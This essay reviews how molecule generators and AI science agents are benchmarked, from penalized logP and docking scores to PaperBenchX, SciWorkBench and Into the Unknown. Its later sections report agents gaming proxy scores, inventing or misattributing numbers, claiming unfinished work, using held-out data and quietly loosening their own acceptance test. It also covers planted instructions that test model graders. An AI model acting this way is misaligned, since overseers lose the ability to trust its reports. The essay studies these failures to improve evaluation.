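$$J(m) = \log P(m) - SA(m) - \text{RingPenalty}(m)$$

Log *P* measures how concentrated a molecule *m* becomes in octanol, an oily alcohol, relative to water. A value of 3 means it is a thousand times more concentrated in the octanol. *SA* is higher for molecules that are harder to make, and the last term penalizes rings of more than six atoms. Each term is usually rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across a reference collection of molecules.

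A long chain of carbon atoms can score very high on the formula with almost no penalty. In RDKit's estimate, each extra carbon with its two hydrogens adds about 0.39 to log *P*, so 20 more carbons add almost 8. The chain has no rings, and lengthening it makes it only slightly harder to synthesize according to *SA*. The formula doesn't limit the chain's length. *Realistic molecule optimization on a learned graph manifold* (2021) confirms that a very long carbon chain gets a very high score, and shows that many generators produce unrealistic molecules to reach such scores.

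Chemists don't want log *P* to be as high as possible. A common rule of thumb for oral drugs is to keep it at 5 or below, because greasy molecules dissolve poorly and stick to many proteins besides the intended one. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization for Automatic Chemical Design* (2017) already called the objective misspecified, but used it anyway to compare with other methods.

Reported records rose from 2.87, for a method from 2017, to 31.40 in *Guiding Deep Molecular Optimization with Genetic Exploration* (2020). Its molecules included long chains of sulfur, which the paper calls unrealistic. The two numbers may not be on the same scale, because *Navigating Chemical Space with Latent Flows* (2024) found that three incompatible ways of calculating the score were in common use. The score was therefore a poor way to compare generators, as well as a poor fit with what chemists want.

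### A generator or its scoring model

The formula for penalized logP is crude. In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) tested whether a model trained on laboratory data is harder to exploit, using data on which molecules act on three proteins. In *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) describe the experiment in detail and dispute what it showed.

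Renz and colleagues split each dataset in half and trained three models of the same type, called random forests, to predict whether a molecule is active:

- The optimization model learned from the first half, and the generators tried to maximize its score.
- A control model learned from the same half but started from a different random seed.
- Another control model learned from the second half.

The optimization score rose well above the two control scores, which sometimes fell. All three should have risen together if the generators were finding molecules that really were active. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting peculiarities of one model and its training data.

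Langevin and colleagues found that the models gave different scores even to ordinary molecules that had not come from a generator. For one protein, EGFR, the held-out molecules with the highest optimization scores, between 0.5 and 0.6, scored less than 0.2 on the model trained on the other half of the data. The datasets were small, with 667 to 842 molecules each and as few as 40 active ones. The gap would have appeared even if the generators were working correctly.

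Langevin and colleagues then set up two tasks on which the models did agree, and started the generators from molecules in the held-out set. The gap largely disappeared. This supports their explanation, but they also changed the starting molecules, so it's hard to know how much each change helped. Some of the generated molecules still contained chains of sulfur atoms and repeated rings that no medicinal chemist would choose, even though all the models scored them highly. The control models used the same kind of input and algorithm as the optimization model, so they could easily make the same mistakes.

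### Docking programs as scoring functions

Another response was to run software that chemists use. García-Ortegón, Simm and colleagues (2021) built the *DOCKSTRING* benchmark around AutoDock Vina, a docking program that tries different positions for a molecule in a protein's binding pocket and estimates how strongly the molecule would bind. A more negative score means stronger binding. One calculation takes about 15 seconds on eight processors. DOCKSTRING provides 58 prepared proteins so that people without docking expertise can run the calculations correctly.

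Docking scores are harder to predict than log *P*. The best machine-learning model García-Ortegón and colleagues tested had an *R*² of 1.000 for log *P*, but its *R*² for five docking targets ranged from 0.627 to 0.910.

Docking scores were easy to exploit even though they were harder to predict. When the researchers used algorithms to search for the best score, most of the algorithms needed only tens of rounds to find molecules that scored far better than any of the 260,000 in the dataset. These molecules were large and greasy. Vina adds up the contacts between molecule and protein, so a bigger molecule tends to score better whether or not it would make a useful drug.

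The researchers therefore added a penalty. For a blood-clotting protein called F2, the objective became

$$f(m) = s(m) + 10\,(1 - \text{QED}(m))$$

where *s* is the docking score and QED is a measure of drug-likeness between 0 and 1. Lower values of *f* are better. A greasy molecule with a docking score of −14 and a QED of 0.1 gets −14 + 9 = −5, while a more drug-like one with −10 and 0.8 gets −10 + 2 = −8 and wins. García-Ortegón and colleagues found that the penalty helped, but it works by putting a simple formula back into the score, and how well it works depends on the weight of 10 that they chose.

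The flaw persisted in 2024, when *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* optimized docking scores alone for another protein and again got greasy molecules, which it describes as not meaningful.

*Tartarus* (2022) extended the use of simulation programs to other design problems, including materials, and scored candidates with quantum chemistry as well as docking. It makes a fair case for using both simple tests and simulations. Simple tests take little compute, so developers can try ideas quickly early on, but chemists have little reason to adopt a design algorithm that has succeeded only on oversimplified tasks.

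### Design agents in 2026

AI agents now do drug design too, and the two main benchmarks of 2026 score them mostly with fast predictors. *SMDD-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets 502 drug-design tasks involving 102 proteins. Its graders include Boltz2, a neural network that predicts how a molecule sits in a protein and how strongly it binds, and ADMET-AI, which predicts properties such as absorption and toxicity.

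GPT-5.4 had the best overall score, 40.2%, but nearly all of it came from lead optimization, in which an agent starts with a molecule that binds and has to improve some properties without spoiling others. GPT-5.4 solved 196 of the 340 lead optimization tasks and only 6 of the other 162. Those 6 included 2 of the 52 tasks that asked for a new core with the same binding pattern, and 1 of the 60 that asked for a molecule built around fragments already placed in the pocket.

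Han and colleagues acknowledge that both predictors, Boltz2 and ADMET-AI, are imperfect, but treat their outputs as the truth within the benchmark, much as a chemist relies on laboratory tests. They allow each agent only 8 calls to Boltz2 and 15 to ADMET-AI per task. This limit imitates the cost of real experiments and leaves an agent little room to search for flaws in the predictors.

Han and colleagues then graded the molecules that agents had mentioned but never tested. On the new-core tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 submitted a successful molecule 3.8% of the time, but 32.7% of the time it had written down at least one that passed. The researchers take this as a sign that agents find good candidates and then fail to pick them. That may be right, but Claude listed about 51 molecules per task, and grading that many with an imperfect predictor also creates many more chances for a bad one to pass.

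*MolDesignBench* (Jeong, Ko and colleagues, 2026) scores 2,000 tasks with even less computation, using RDKit formulas and predictors of drug properties but no simulation. The agent has a tool that calculates all 15 properties the grader uses. Even so, GPT-5.4 succeeded on only 38% of the tasks that required designing a molecule from scratch and 43% of those that started from an existing one.

Part of the difficulty was that the brief implied some requirements without stating them. When Jeong and colleagues spelled them all out, Qwen3-235B's success rate at designing molecules from scratch rose from 19% to 35%. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never recognized an impossible request, a weakness that agents also showed in Crucible. These findings about agents are useful, but getting them didn't require a physical simulation. The scores are already out of date, since the best models tested in both benchmarks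 are older than the leading models of late 2026. They also count molecules that satisfied a predictor, so they don't show how many would bind in a more careful simulation or in a laboratory.

### When optimization breaks the link

Any imperfect score will flatter its winners. Suppose a molecule's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that both follow a bell curve around zero with variances σ<sub>t</sub>² and σ<sub>e</sub>². The expected true quality *t* of a molecule with score *s* is then

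$$\mathbb{E}[t \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2}\,s$$

If true quality and scoring error have equal variances, the score correlates fairly well with true quality (0.71), but a molecule that scores 4 has an expected quality of only 2. Langevin and colleagues' result resembles this case. The best scores can be too high even when no generator exploits the scoring method, and choosing the molecule with the highest score is still sensible.

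With a carbon chain, the score's error is no longer random. Each extra carbon raises the score but makes the molecule no better as a drug, and probably makes it worse. The score may have worked well on ordinary molecules, but the search is now producing molecules unlike them.

A substitute score can be good for choosing among existing candidates but bad as a target for optimization. On 24 of the proteins in DOCKSTRING, docking scores generally picked out known active molecules better than log *P* or QED did, although García-Ortegón and colleagues had selected those proteins because docking worked well on them. Optimizing for the best possible score from the same docking program produced very large, greasy molecules.

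More accurate software should make a simple score harder to exploit, but it can't supply a requirement that the score leaves out. In *TRACE* (2026), an algorithm used density functional theory to redesign an iron-containing catalyst, aiming to raise the energy needed to remove the iron atom so that the catalyst would last longer in acid. After 80 candidates, the best value had risen from 0.42 to 2.59 electronvolts. That may be a real improvement, but the score didn't include whether the molecule still works as a catalyst or whether anyone can make it. The best candidates bore little resemblance to the starting molecule, and nobody has tested them in a laboratory. *TRACE* calls for competing objectives and experiments as the next step.

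The same distinction applies to tests of agents. Zhang and colleagues found that performance on single tasks correlates with performance on workflows, which is evidence that single tasks are a reasonable way to compare agents that haven't been trained on them. If developers start training on them, agents could learn the file formats and checks without getting better at whole calculations. The risk is greater with SMDD-Bench, which Han and colleagues intend for training agents as well as testing them. Eight calls to Boltz2 give an agent little chance to exploit it, but training could involve millions, and someone would then have to check again whether higher scores still go with better molecules.

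## The case for judging the evidence as well as the answer

A molecule can satisfy a predictor and still be useless as a drug. Similarly, a simulation result can match its reference answer even though the agent guessed, copied the number from a paper or made two errors that cancelled out. In one Crucible Bench task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to compute the energy difference between two shapes of a molecule. The tool rejected four of the agent's eight planned calculations because they would have exceeded the computing budget. The agent noted that the remaining results weren't enough, filled the gap by scaling a correction from the other shape, and submitted 4.50 kcal/mol. Liu and colleagues report that this was twice the reference value, so the grader marked it wrong. But the tolerance was 1 kcal/mol, so the grader would have marked the answer right if the same guesswork had happened to give 3.0.

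Researchers who hold the third view want graders to examine how the agent got its result and to give full credit only if the inputs describe the right system, the calculation ran properly and the analysis supports the conclusion. Two benchmarks from late 2026 take this approach, one for simulations and one mainly for laboratory data.

### Reproducing a paper from scratch

In *PaperBenchX*, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) give agents 93 published papers and ask them to reproduce a key result from each. The agents work in ten software environments, including HFSS for antennas, Lumerical and Meep for optics, and Quantum ESPRESSO for the electronic structure of materials. The tasks span 12 research areas, but 70 of the 93 concern devices that handle radio waves or light, and only four concern materials science.

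The agent receives the paper, a description of the task, the installed software and a skeleton of the program it has to write. The description specifies what to reproduce, under which conditions, and what evidence to deliver. The agent doesn't see the expert's working solution, the files it produced, or the rubric with its tolerances. But it can read the published result in the paper, so it could pass a simple comparison with that result by copying it.

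Clean replay prevents this. The agent delivers its code along with one script that runs everything, and the evaluation software then takes three steps:

1. It deletes the results and temporary files that the agent left behind and resets the container.
2. It restores only the submitted package and runs the script under a time limit, without network access or access to the hidden files.
3. It saves whatever the run produces as read-only evidence.

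Only this evidence earns credit, so if the agent reports that a calculation converged, the replay must have produced a record of it. Programs check what they can, such as units, file formats and whether values fall within tolerance. GPT-5.6 Sol judges the requirements that need scientific interpretation, using the rubric and the expert's files.

Much of this method comes from *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), in which agents had to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers. The researchers reran each submission on a fresh machine, and a language model graded it against a rubric written with one of the original paper's authors. Wu and colleagues list PaperBench as lacking replay-based verification, which seems unfair given those reruns. The difference is that PaperBench gives some credit for code that looks correct even if it never runs successfully, while PaperBenchX gives credit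 only for what the replay regenerates.

Each requirement in a PaperBenchX rubric has a weight, and the score for a task is

$$R = \sum_i w_i s_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

where *s*<sub>i</sub> is the score for requirement *i*, from 0 to 1, and *w*<sub>i</sub> is its weight. The median task has 38 requirements. A task counts as fully reproduced only if *R* is above 0.9. An agent that meets everything except requirements worth 12% of the weight therefore gets 0.88 in partial credit but no full reproduction.

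### One grating, from paper to rubric

Wu and colleagues have published 12 of the tasks. One is based on *Controlling Fano resonances in multilayer dielectric gratings towards optical bistable devices* (Hoang, Ngo and colleagues, 2018), which used Meep to simulate, step by step in time, how light waves move through a stack of six thin layers. The layers alternate between two kinds of glass, and narrow air slots cut through the whole stack every 900 nanometres.

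At certain wavelengths, some of the light gets caught in the layers and leaks out slowly. It interferes with the light that took the direct route, which produces a sharp, lopsided feature in the spectrum called a Fano resonance:

$$T(\varepsilon) = F\,\frac{(\varepsilon+q)^2}{1+\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{2(\omega-\omega_0)}{\Gamma}$$

Here *T* is the share of light transmitted, ω is the light's frequency, ω<sub>0</sub> is the resonant frequency and Γ is the width of the resonance. The number *q* sets how lopsided the feature is, and *F* sets its height. The ratio ω<sub>0</sub>/Γ is the quality factor, *Q*. A high *Q* means a narrow resonance that holds light for a long time.

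Hoang and colleagues found a resonance at 1,607.7 nanometres with a *Q* of 17,647 for slots 30 nanometres wide. With slots 150 nanometres wide, the resonance moved to 1,455.3 nanometres and *Q* fell to 772.

The narrow slots are the hard case because their resonance is only 0.09 nanometres wide (1,607.7 divided by 17,647). An agent that computed the spectrum at every whole nanometre would probably miss it. The trapped light also needs about 2,800 oscillations to lose most of its energy. If the agent stops the simulation too early, Meep will finish normally and may still give roughly the right wavelength for the resonance, but the resonance will look too broad and the *Q* will be too low.

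An agent could simulate the wrong slots and still pass a loose comparison of wavelengths. Under MDGYM's 5% tolerance, any wavelength within 80 nanometres of the published one would pass, and the resonances for 30- and 50-nanometre slots are only 26 nanometres apart.

In the PaperBenchX task, the agent has to simulate slots of four widths, plus an uncut stack as a control. It has seven hours and eight processors. It must deliver the raw spectra, the program's logs, the fits, a separate calculation of how the trapped light decays, and repeat runs at finer settings. If it can't identify a resonance, it has to report that and may not fill in the paper's value. The rubric turns these instructions into requirements such as the following:

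| Stage | Requirement | An error it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Modeling | The simulated stack has six layers, and the slots go all the way through | Slots cut only into the top layer |
| Execution | The replay produces real Meep logs and raw data | Numbers copied from the paper |
| Validation | Reflected and transmitted light add up to the incoming light | A run that stopped too early |
| Validation | The fitted resonance agrees with the separate decay calculation | A bad fit to the spectrum |
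| Validation | Finer settings give nearly the same answer | A grid that was too coarse |

Several of these checks work without the published answer, so a researcher simulating a new grating could use them too. The grader accepts other file layouts and converts units, but it doesn't fill in missing units.

### Partial credit and full reproductions

GPT-6 Astra did best on PaperBenchX, averaging 59.08% of the available credit, but it fully reproduced only 13 of the 93 papers, or 13.98%. The table shows five of the ten agents and the average for all ten.

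| Agent | Average credit | Papers fully reproduced | Modeling | Execution | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 59.1% | 13 | 72.7% | 69.4% | 52.8% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 58.2% | 12 | 71.0% | 69.9% | 51.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.1% | 9 | 69.9% | 71.2% | 45.3% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 52.5% | 7 | 67.0% | 67.2% | 47.8% |
| Claude Code, HY3 | 27.5% | 2 | 36.8% | 40.6% | 19.7% |
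| Average of all ten | 49.3% | 8 | 62.7% | 61.8% | 42.9% |

Fable 5.1 refused 11 of the tasks, and Opus 5 attempted those in its place. Each agent has one scored result per task, so a difference of one paper means very little.

Every agent in the table lost the most points at validation, where it had to extract the relevant quantities and show that they supported the paper's claim. The averages suggest that validation makes up roughly two thirds of the overall score. If so, an agent with perfect modeling and execution would still need more than 85% on validation to pass the threshold. In 304 attempts, the agent earned at least 80% on both modeling and execution, but only 53 of those attempts counted as full reproductions.

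There were 71 tasks that no agent completed. They are possible in principle, because an expert's solution had run successfully for each. But that expert had also chosen the paper and defined the task. Nobody has measured how many of the 93 papers a specialist could reproduce starting with only what the agents received, and the number could be well below 93.

Wu and colleagues describe a task about a smartphone antenna in which GPT-6 Astra defined a critical length but never used it in the model. HFSS ran anyway, and some secondary results came out right, but the antenna didn't perform as published at its main frequency. In another task, on a device that couples light into a chip, GPT-6 Astra got full credit for execution but only 41.9% for validation. Kimi K3 built the best model of that device, but its results contained "not a number".

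Wu and colleagues take such cases as evidence that agreement with the final output isn't enough. But these outputs were wrong, so comparing them with the published values would have caught the errors too. The rubric mainly helped here by locating the mistake. Copied and lucky answers are the stronger argument for judging the evidence, because the number alone would mislead the grader.

### Messy data from the laboratory

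*SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different team from CompMat-Bench, extends the argument from simulations to experiments. Its 98 tasks, chosen from 647 candidates, cover biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. The agent typically gets data from a published experiment or a private research project and has to decide which measurements to trust, how to clean and analyze them, and what conclusion they support.

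Zhang and colleagues say that most existing benchmarks replace this work with artificial or highly structured tasks. They compare seven benchmarks on five features, such as whether the agent sees raw observations and whether it has to reason about uncertain evidence. Only SciWorkBench gets full marks on all five, which is unsurprising because its builders chose the features. They give Terminal-Bench-Science no credit for avoiding science-themed puzzles. That may be fair for a task that asks for a proof in Lean, but "puzzle" is a strange description of sorting Greenland's lakes with satellite images.

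The published example is also fairly structured. It concerns ruthenium oxide catalysts, which help split water in acid but vary enormously in how long they last. The agent gets 118 files and has to choose among five explanations, including that the metal dissolves, that something changes inside the catalyst, or that processes inside the catalyst and at its surface act together. The last is correct, but an agent might well guess it because it combines two of the others.

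The rubric gives only 5 of its 100 points for choosing the right explanation. It gives 30 for calculated values, 20 each for auditing the data, comparing the explanations, and the report with its chain of reasoning, and 5 for a file inventory and a figure. This illustrates why someone might want to grade the evidence.

One of the calculated values is the ratio between the lifetimes of two electrodes. The first lasted 549.0 hours and the other 64.1 seconds, so the ratio is

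$$\frac{549.0 \times 3600}{64.1} \approx 30{,}833$$

An agent that overlooked the units would get 8.6. The grader accepts values within 0.1%.

About half the points go to counts and values like this one, which a short program could check. Zhang and colleagues use a language model as the grader because open-ended research can't always be reduced to one number. That is a good reason to have a model assess whether the agent used data to justify rejecting each alternative, but a weak reason to have it check arithmetic. The rubric also gives points for particular calculations, although the instructions leave that choice to the agent. An agent with a different but sound analysis could lose points.

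In another SciWorkBench task, the agent had to simulate a quantum process and confirm that the result didn't depend on its numerical settings. It changed several settings, got nearly identical values and treated this as convergence. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the settings weren't affecting the calculation as they should. A program that only checked whether the values agreed would have accepted this result, but a careful reader might notice that they agreed more closely than expected.

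### The same models in two harnesses

GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex got the best score on SciWorkBench, 57.38 out of 100. Opus 5 in Claude Code scored 57.31, and Qwen3.8-Max came third with 49.43. The tests didn't include GPT-6 Astra or any Fable model, so the best agents of late 2026 would probably score higher.

Zhang and colleagues ran four of the models in both harnesses.

| Model | Claude Code | Codex | Difference |
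|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 47.42 | 40.82 | +6.60 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46.97 | 32.85 | +14.12 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 32.04 | 37.63 | −5.59 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.12 | 37.59 | −15.47 |

The four models' average score was almost the same in both harnesses, at 37.1 in Claude Code and 37.2 in Codex. But their ranking changed a good deal, and GLM-5.3-Flash went from a close second to last. Zhang and colleagues had little money for repeated runs, so the smaller differences may be noise. Differences of 14 or 15 points across 98 tasks are less likely to be.

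The near-tie at the top between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 is hard to interpret as a comparison of models because each ran only in its own company's harness. GPT-5.6 Sol also used its maximum thinking setting, while Opus 5 used one labeled "high".

### What programs and models each miss

The third view is about what to grade, and leaves open who or what should grade it. A program can examine evidence as well as answers. For example, Crucible Bench's grader checks that an agent tested the reaction it recommends, and PaperBenchX uses programs to check logs and raw data before a model sees them.

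Liu and colleagues use no model graders because systematic biases can shift their scores. They cite *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with Crucible. In that study, seven language models scored answers from 1 to 10. The researchers added irrelevant cues, such as a label attributing the answer to GPT-2 or a note that 87% of reviewers had disliked it, without changing the substance of the answers. The scores shifted, and negative cues had larger effects than positive ones.

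This is a real problem, but the study is only indirect evidence about PaperBenchX. Its graders included GPT-4o-mini and other models much older than GPT-5.6 Sol. They also gave each answer an overall score, which is probably more open to vague impressions than a specific question such as whether a log shows six layers. Wu and colleagues test their graders on submissions containing planted instructions, to see whether an agent's report can lead the grader to give unearned credit.

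Program checks avoid this kind of bias but have other weaknesses. Liu and colleagues sort some failed answers into a category called "valid but not the reference". It includes workable synthesis routes that differ from the patent's, which a chemist might accept, and molecules with the right formula but the wrong structure, which a chemist would reject. The program gives both zero, so someone who knows the chemistry has to read the answers to tell them apart.

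A model grader could do some of that reading, but it can also overlook evidence. PaperBench's grader often couldn't fit a whole submission into its context, so it ranked the files by relevance and read only the top ten. It would miss a decisive mistake in any other file.

### How often model graders agree with experts

Neither PaperBenchX nor SciWorkBench reports how often GPT-5.6 Sol's grades match experts' grades. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their grader needs more validation. The best available evidence comes from other benchmarks.

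Starace and colleagues had experts grade a set of PaperBench submissions and compared the experts' verdicts with those of several models. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a grader's passes that were correct with the share of deserved passes it found. A perfect grader scores 1, and random grading scored 0.49. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.83 and cost about $66 per submission. Models have improved since then, but scientific evidence that is harder to grade could offset some of the gain.

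Other studies report agreement after correcting for chance, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases in which two graders agree and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a model and a panel of experts agreed on 92% of the checks of whether a proposed law was valid. About 56% agreement would have occurred by chance, so κ is (0.92 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.82. The experts agreed with one another to a similar degree, between 0.82 and 0.91.

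Agreement is often lower on less precise questions. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts' majority 73.9% of the time about which of two research plans was better, but κ was only 0.27. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found F1 scores of 0.72 to 0.76 when graders marked requirements yes or no, and scores about 0.2 lower when they could also give partial credit. *Into the Unknown* (2026) reports 80% agreement with experts on major weaknesses in research, but 69% on scientific quality and impact. These results favor rubrics made of small, concrete requirements, like the ones Wu and colleagues wrote.

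A clearer rubric may not be enough to fix the remaining errors in model grading. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric made model graders agree more with one another but not with people. Two models that give the same grade may be making the same mistake. The research organization RAND found average errors of 9 to 25 percentage points across its automatic graders, and its best single grader did about as well as a small group of non-experts.

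Errors in individual grades matter less for an average over 93 tasks, provided they go in both directions. They matter much more for PaperBenchX's 90% threshold. If a flawless submission is graded on 38 equally weighted yes-or-no requirements, it can lose three and still count as a full reproduction. About 88% of such submissions will pass if the grader wrongly rejects 5% of the requirements at random, but only about 46% will pass if it wrongly rejects 10%.

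Some evidence suggests that graders err in that direction. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, model graders nearly always agreed when people found a requirement unmet, but were stricter than people about accepting one as met. PaperBenchX probably has less of this problem than the calculation suggests, because programs check some requirements and the researchers tested each rubric on workflows they knew to be good. Still, a slightly strict grader could explain some of the gap between 59% average credit and 14% full reproduction.

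### When the grader is also a contestant

GPT-5.6 Sol graded both benchmarks and was also tested on both. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether models favor their own answers when they give yes-or-no verdicts on requirements that a program can verify. When an answer failed a requirement, some models were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if it was their own. At that rate, a model that wrongly passed 10% of other models' failures would wrongly pass more than 15% of its own.

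On SciWorkBench, that difference could add about 2 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The model missed about 43% of the credit, and wrongly granting it 5% of the missed credit would add 2.15 points. It led Opus 5 by 0.07 points. There is no direct evidence that the grader favored its own work here, but the lead is so small that favoritism could have decided first place.

Zhang and colleagues removed model names from the files before grading. This guards against graders being swayed by a famous name, but it may do little about self-preference, a grader's tendency to favor its own answers. In the medical tests in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), graders favored their own answers slightly less when they were told which model had written each one. The preference must therefore have come mostly from something in the answers themselves, such as their style or kind of reasoning.

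On PaperBenchX, GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth, behind GPT-6 Astra and two Fable models. That is mildly reassuring about its grading, but bias could still have raised it from fifth place to fourth. Models can also give inflated scores to others from the same company, and GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by less than one point.

Using graders from different companies would help, although Pombal and colleagues found that this reduces self-preference without removing it. PaperBenchX saves the evidence from every replay, so another company's model could grade the same files without rerunning any simulations. Experts could also grade a sample of the files to show which model graded more accurately.

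## Whether the agent did the work it reports

Even an impartial grader can be misled about what happened, because the agent wrote most of what the grader reads. Before a benchmark credits evidence, someone has to confirm that the agent's own calculations produced it.

### Four cases behind one number

Suppose a task asks for the diffusion coefficient of TIP4P/2005 water. The reference answer is 2.30 × 10⁻⁹ square metres per second and the tolerance is 5%, so the grader accepts anything from about 2.19 to 2.41. Four agents might answer like this:

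| Case | What the agent did | Answer (10⁻⁹ m²/s) | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented number | Ran nothing and wrote down a plausible value | 2.3 | Correct |
| Unsupported number | Presented a short test run at the wrong temperature as its final result | 2.4 | Correct |
| Shortcut | Copied the answer from a file that an earlier run had left behind | 2.30 | Correct |
| Honest error | Ran the full simulation but forgot the correction for the size of the box | 1.8 | Wrong |

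A grader that checks only the answers gives full marks to the three agents with misleading reports and a zero to the agent that described its work accurately. If the first agent had guessed 1.8, it would also have received a zero, and a developer looking at the two scores couldn't tell which agent needed to learn about box sizes and which needed to stop making up results.

Qwen3-Coder's answers to MDGYM problems it never tried to simulate are examples of the first case, and the energy that DeepSeek-V4-Pro pieced together in Crucible Bench is one of the second. Neither shows that the agent meant to deceive anyone. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) calls a pass "unearned" if the agent didn't reach it by an admissible route, and a "violation" only if there is also evidence of deliberate exploitation that affected the grade.

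### Follow-ups to 15 papers

*Into the Unknown*, released in October 2026, tests agents on research questions with no known answer. Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to 15 papers, mostly their own. One follow-up is to find where a theory of how laser beams exchange energy in a plasma stops matching simulations. Another is to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate.

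There is no reference answer to compare a follow-up paper against, so the scientists set conditions that it has to meet. The paper must be an accurate account of the work (integrity), include everything the task requires (completeness) and reach the scientific standard the scientist set (sufficiency). The agent sees all of these conditions before it starts. It also gets the original paper with its code and data, internet access, and either eight H200 graphics processors or a 32-thread machine. There is no time limit, and the harness can restart an agent that stops too early. The agent submits a paper, its code and its logs.

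Nine agents each wrote all 15 follow-ups. None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. Only one submission, by GPT-6 Astra, was complete, and none reached the scientists' standard.

The integrity check has about 18 yes-or-no items per submission, such as whether the numbers in the paper trace back to the logs, whether the code does what the paper describes, and whether the agent kept its test data separate. Claude Opus 5 drafted the rubrics and the scientists edited them. GPT-6 Astra then graded each submission four times. An item passes if at least three of the four runs pass it, and a submission passes only if every item does.

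The most common problem was a mismatch between the paper and its code, found in 90 submissions. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68, the agent claimed work it hadn't completed. Many submissions had more than one of these problems. Shortcuts were less common. In 23 submissions, the judge found that the agent had used held-out data during development, and in 2, that it had presented hard-coded values as computed results.

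*Into the Unknown* describes all 114 failures as "not honest", which is too strong. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) reviewed the judge's explanations and found cases such as a paper that claimed 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320, and one that claimed ten repeat runs where the agent had done nine. These statements are false and a reader should know about them, but a careless person could make the same mistakes. The benchmark has no human submissions for comparison, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues point to an automated check of psychology papers that found at least one inconsistent statistic in about half of them.

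Lowering the pass threshold to 90% of the items, which usually allows one miss, shows which agents failed because of a single slip. GPT-6 Astra rises from 11 passes to 13, GPT-5.6 Sol from 6 to 9, and Claude Opus 5.5 from 4 to 9. The other six agents still have no passes.

The researchers also read 64 of the agents' trajectories by hand. In 58, the agent accepted a weak check of its own work. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then built its completion checker from that program's list, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete. This looks like an honest error that led to a false claim.

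Kimi K3's behavior in the plasma task is harder to excuse. It had shortened the simulation and planned to accept the result only if the computed gain was within 0.35 of the published value. The gain was off by 0.85, so its plan required it to adjust the simulation once and test again. Instead, it switched to comparing only the trend and described this as its planned fallback.

### How far to trust the integrity check

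The judge's four runs disagreed about the integrity verdict for only 11 of the 135 submissions. But the judge could have made the same mistake in all four runs, and the benchmark's comparison with experts doesn't show whether it did, because nobody asked the experts to check the integrity verdicts. They judged whether the papers met their goals and how good the science was, and the grader matched all 41 of their judgments about the goals.

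Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, regrade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and rubric. It passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. The two judges agreed on 22 of the 30. If the second judge's verdicts differed at the same rate across the whole benchmark, it would fail about 84 submissions instead of 114. That is still most of them, but the number depends on the judge, and no experts have checked which judge is more accurate.

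The ranking is better supported than the failure rate. GPT-6 Astra graded its own submissions and came first, which would normally be suspicious. But Opus 5.5, which was also judging its own company's agents, found that OpenAI's agents had the fewest integrity problems too.

### Invented or misplaced

Alfaqeeh and colleagues labeled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand to find out what the unsupported numbers were. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the rest, 158 traced back to the right result and 53 didn't. Forty-seven of those 53 appeared in the agent's files as the value of something else, and the other 6 didn't appear at all. In one case, the agent reported a standard deviation as the error. In another, it credited its new method with the baseline's score. The researchers conclude that agents mostly attach real numbers to the wrong results and seldom invent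 them.

The researchers' own data make this less certain. An agent's files can contain so many values that almost any number turns up in them by chance. When the researchers altered reported numbers slightly, so that they were certainly wrong, 88% still matched something in the files, about the same as the share of unsupported numbers that did (47 of 53, or 89%). An invented number would therefore probably have appeared in the files too. The standard deviation is a convincing case of misplacement because it describes the same kind of error in a related experiment. It is much less convincing that an agent took a quantum-circuit overhead of 1.57 from a line recording that a step lasted 1.57 seconds.

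The 6 missing numbers don't prove invention either. Some came from earlier papers, and the agent may have computed others without saving them.

### Saying that the work is finished

In *FrontierChallenge* (2026), Su, Feng and colleagues tested whether agents could complete a specified scientific task. The 97 tasks cover fields such as quantum chemistry, molecular dynamics and materials characterization, and many use real programs such as ORCA, CP2K and LAMMPS. In one task, the agent gets 18 microscope images of a wound closing in a layer of cells. It has to measure the gap in each image, calculate how fast the cells migrated, run the statistical tests, and deliver a script, two tables, two plots and a report.

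An agent passes a task only if it scores at least 99.9 out of 100 points. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 87.9 points but passed only 20 tasks, or 20.6%, and Grok 4.6 also passed 20. In electrochemistry, the best average was 94.9 points, but no agent passed a task.

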